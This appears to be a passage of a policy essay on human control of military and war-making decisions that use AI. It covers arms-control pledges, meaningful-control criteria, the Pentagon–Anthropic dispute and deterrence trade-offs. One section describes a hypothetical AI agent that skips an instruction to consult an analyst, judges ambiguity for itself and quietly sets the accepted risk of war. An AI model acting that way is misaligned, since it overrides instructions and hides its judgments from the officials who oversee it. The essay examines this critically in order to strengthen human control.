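Five commitments matter most for decisions about war. None is legally binding, and the UN text is a negotiating draft.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China | Military uses of AI generally, plus the same nuclear actions |
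| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN draft text, December 2025 | Negotiators under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | "Major military actions" |

The 2022 pledge goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding because it covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision, which seems to include early warning. A president who ordered a launch because of a machine's false alarm would have kept to the Biden–Xi understanding. The pledge still requires only human "control and involvement", and a duty officer who reads a machine's summary and forwards it is involved. Russia joined neither commitment.

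The Blueprint came out of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support had shrunk by the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint, did not sign.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but not sufficient. Governments have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold each other to it, and the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each plans to apply it.

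The UN negotiations concern weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the Convention have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the weapons' use complies with international law, especially the law on how wars are fought. That law does not cover the decision to start a war. Erskine and Miller call the neglect of decisions to go to war a "conspicuous blind spot" in discussions of regulation.

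The newest commitment is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second promise is narrower because it covers only major actions. In Deeks's scenario of two states' underwater vehicles, the first warning shot would hardly count as a major action, but it could lead to war.

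The US-China agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). But China's account included a general line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

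Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, both agreed in September. If one side's AI system sank the other's ship by mistake, its government could use the channel to explain before the other retaliated, provided both governments already trusted it.

### What control requires

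Most of these commitments leave "control" undefined. Scholars have tried to specify when human control is *meaningful*, and Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, give four conditions for it. The person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time and step in when something goes wrong, and others must be able to hold that person responsible for the outcome.

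*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns a similar list into a score for how well a state can understand a system, predict it, override it, find time to intervene and audit its decisions afterwards. Override gets the largest weight, 0.30, although the paper acknowledges that no published study supports particular weights. Whatever the weights, adding up the ratings seems a mistake, because failing badly on one condition can be enough to lose control. People can't use an override if they have no time to intervene, yet if the weights sum to 1, a system that left them no time could still score above 0.70 by doing perfectly on everything else.

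The list also needs adjusting for a cabinet. The ability to override the system matters a great deal for an automated defence, but a decision-support system takes no action that ministers would need to stop. Their control depends more on whether they understand the advice, have time to question it and can get information from elsewhere. Renic adds that they must be inclined to reason about the ethics of what they are doing. No interface can guarantee that inclination, though a bad one can discourage it.

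Voters may not press governments to go much further than the pledges. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as automation increased, and in every country it was lowest for machines that kill without human control. People objected much less to other uses. Unexpectedly, those who thought AI riskier were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

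### How an agent can take over the analysis

An AI agent can weaken human control over the analysis even if a president signs every order. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, explains how this could happen on the battlefield. An agent built on a language model receives a goal in ordinary words, divides it into tasks, carries them out with its tools, checks the results and repeats the process until it classes the goal as achieved. Older software could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter only if a programmer had anticipated that event. A commander can now tell an agent that one of several trucks may contain a hostage and ask it to find out which.

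Armed forces want this flexibility. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

The same thing could happen well above the battlefield. Suppose a national security adviser asks an agent whether a neighbouring state is preparing to attack. The agent has to decide what counts as preparing. It points a satellite at the northern border instead of the southern one, and gives a fuel shipment more weight than a diplomat's reassurances. Its memory contains a similar shipment that preceded a raid last spring, so it accepts weaker evidence this time. It is supposed to follow an instruction to consult an analyst if the evidence is ambiguous, but it also decides what counts as ambiguous, and it consults nobody. By evening the president has a clear two-page assessment and three options,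 and she approves one.

A person approved the action, but the agent decided what to look for and when to ask for help, and it interpreted the evidence and its instructions. Davidovic thinks human judgment must be at least part of the explanation for an outcome. She compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor whose police officer mentions that the suspect owned the right kind of gun but leaves out an alibi supported by video. To explain why an innocent person was charged, we would look first at what the officer left out.

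Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they build and test an agent may not be enough, because an agent that rewrites its plans as circumstances change can end up too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. The agent also does far too much for people to follow while it works, so they would need a second agent to supervise it. They would then be judging whether the second agent was working properly rather than whether the neighbour was about to attack.

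Her argument seems stronger for targets than for wars. When a force hits 1,000 targets in a day, the data may almost entirely explain why it hit one truck and not another. A decision to go to war also depends on what a government values, and another president with the same two pages might have called the neighbour's prime minister instead. Presidents have also always relied on officials to choose what they read, although an official can at least defend the choice.

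The argument regains much of its force if the agent interprets the goal as well as the evidence. A president who asks for options to "restore deterrence at acceptable risk" has not said how much risk is acceptable. The agent has to assume a level of risk to rank the options, and she may approve the top one without learning that the agent treated a one-in-ten chance of a wider war as acceptable.

Designers may well build systems that involve people only at the end. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a conceptual design for Brazil's armed forces, would use AI agents at every level from administration to strategy to shorten the time between a relevant event and a set of options. People would keep meaningful control over "the highest-impact decisions", but agents would already have helped select the relevant events and suggest the options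 before such a decision reached a person.

### Who sets the limits

Even a good limit on AI needs somebody with the authority to impose it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after a dispute over who could set such limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

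The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces operate. On this view, a supplier that can forbid certain uses of its product has a say over defence policy that voters did not give it, and a commander can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of a war. Pentagon officials also said they did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as already illegal.

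Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer is well placed to know its product's weaknesses. Its supporters can add that the law was written before such systems existed, and that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, since the government can buy from another supplier. The government describes the designation as a security precaution, while Anthropic considers it punishment.

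Courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

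Neither of the limits Anthropic wanted would have prevented a president from asking Claude whether to attack another country. But the government's worry about a developer's influence is relevant to such advice. If models acquire preferences in training, as Payne suspected of GPT-5.2, a government has good reason to want to know what those preferences are, even if the developer accepts every contract term.

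Company rules are also a weak long-term safeguard. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons, and that Google removed its promise not to build weapons in February 2025. Meta kept its written ban on military use but gave American defence agencies access to its models through partners. A defence minister's memo can change just as quickly. A law would normally last longer, and legislators would have to defend any change to it in public.

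### Making control real

Many of the most detailed proposals for human control over decisions to go to war come from a research project at the Australian National University. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects the project's recommendations to the Australian government, which funded the work. The recommendations are mostly sensible, but each has drawbacks, which the list covers in less detail than the benefits.

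Renic, one of the project's contributors, wants governments to keep some slack in their decision processes, so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations that the software was not designed for. He compares a fully optimised process to the "just in time" supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. A cabinet could, for example, adopt a rule that it must meet twice, with a night in between, before starting a war. Renic accepts that slack is inefficient. The delay may also give the enemy time to move its missiles, or allow the plan to leak.

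He also wants tests for "suffocation points", the points in a process where people lose meaningful control. Virtual reality exercises could put ministers through the same crisis with six hours to decide, then one hour, then ten minutes. The organisers could plant a false report in each version to see when ministers stopped noticing. Such exercises would take up much of senior people's time, and nobody in them would be as frightened as in a real crisis. A planted error also tests only whether ministers notice a false fact, not whether they decide well, because experts will disagree about which decision was wise. Still, the tests seem a good place to start because their results would help a government decide how much slack it needs.

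Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two engineers on the project, recommend writing down what each system does and what the people who work with it are responsible for. They suggest that an independent regulator could check the risk assessments, as regulators do for nuclear power. A regulator might have asked why the warning about military exercises was in an annex, but it would need access to some of a state's most closely guarded secrets. Naming a responsible official can simply make it easier to find a scapegoat, and the official also needs the authority to send a briefing back.

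The sociologist Jenny Davis argues for "experts in the loop". She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists, not technicians, to be the core decision-makers, with enough training to understand how the software works. But experts are expensive to train and, as Friedman's survey showed, often overconfident. Davis would also prohibit automating decisions to use force. That would remove the worst cases of automated self-defence, but a state would have to give up any counterattack that only a machine could launch in time.

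Other proposals aim to ensure that someone questions AI output. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo wants a permanent "challenge function", meaning staff who routinely question AI-assisted intelligence long before a crisis. This would help against automation bias, but colleagues soon learn to ignore someone whose job is to object. Sienknecht's oversight body would include lawyers, ethicists and members of civil society as well as developers and officials. It would bring in views that a defence ministry may lack, but it would also admit more people to secret deliberations, and a leader in a hurry could disregard its advice.

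Davidovic thinks a ban on using agents to combine battlefield data is unrealistic. She warns that a human signature on work nobody could check is "window dressing" that distracts from better safeguards. She also suggests writing some limits in ordinary code that no language model interprets. Such code could stop the adviser's agent from issuing a warning of attack until two analysts had opened the original reports. That would slow the agent down and give up part of the advantage the government bought it for.

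Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states set up automated "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, report regularly on how their militaries use AI, and accept independent audits. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but to check software they need to see how it works, and a rival who knew where the firebreaks were might exploit them. States could begin by sharing less sensitive information, such as which decisions they never automate.

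### Slow decisions and deterrence

A government that adopts all of this may make good decisions too late. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's collection, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions so much that it no longer deters its enemies. On this view, insisting on human control could cause the war it was meant to prevent, because an enemy that expects to seize an island before its rival finishes deliberating has less reason to hold back.

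Some decisions in war, such as whether to intercept an incoming missile, must be made too quickly for a cabinet to meet. A state can automate missile interception and the blocking of cyber attacks, and still leave people to decide whether to strike the country that seems to be responsible. The line between defence and attack isn't always clear, because some defences work by disabling an attacker's computers, but separating the two removes much of the supposed conflict between speed and control.

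Decisions to go to war are often less urgent than they feel. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and the American-led coalition took more than five months to begin its counterattack but still won easily. Fast targeting did not bring the United States a quick end to its war with Iran. These are only two cases, and it helped the coalition greatly that Iraq stopped at the Saudi border.

A small state that an invader could overrun in a weekend can't wait five months, but it can decide in advance that its troops will resist if foreign tanks cross the border. This resembles automated self-defence, but a column of tanks on the main road is much harder to misread than a pattern in radar data, and the soldiers who carry out the order can still see if something is wrong. Such standing orders give up some flexibility for speed, but they don't require a machine to decide that a war has begun.

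The objection is hardest to answer for nuclear threats, because human control may make them less credible. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a border province is probably bluffing, and the enemy knows it. If a machine will carry out the threat and nobody can stop it, the enemy has more reason to give in. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea with British members of parliament and members of the public. They found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible and more effective than threats that left the launch decision to people, even when the threatening state was trying to change the status quo in its favour.

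The finding is plausible, though people reading about an imaginary crisis may react differently from a government facing a real one. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves regard such threats as extremely dangerous, and a calculation supports them. Suppose winning the dispute is worth 100 and a nuclear war is a loss of 100,000. With a person in control, the enemy gives in 60 per cent of the time and the leader backs down otherwise, so the threat is worth 60 on average. Suppose automation makes the enemy give in 90 per cent of the time. The expected gain rises to 90, but the machine fires in the other 10 per cent of cases, which adds an expected loss of 10,000. The automated threat would be the better choice only if the enemy gave in more than 99.96 per cent of the time, even without counting false alarms.

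An automated promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack is easier to defend, because by the time it is carried out, the state may already have lost nearly everything. It might also make leaders calmer, since they would not have to launch on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. But the machine would have to establish that an attack had taken place, and one false alarm could kill millions of people. A state can get much of the same benefit from submarines that would survive a first strike and communications that would still work afterwards. These are expensive, and better sensors may make submarines easier to find, but as long as both can survive an attack, a president has time to check whether an alarm is real.
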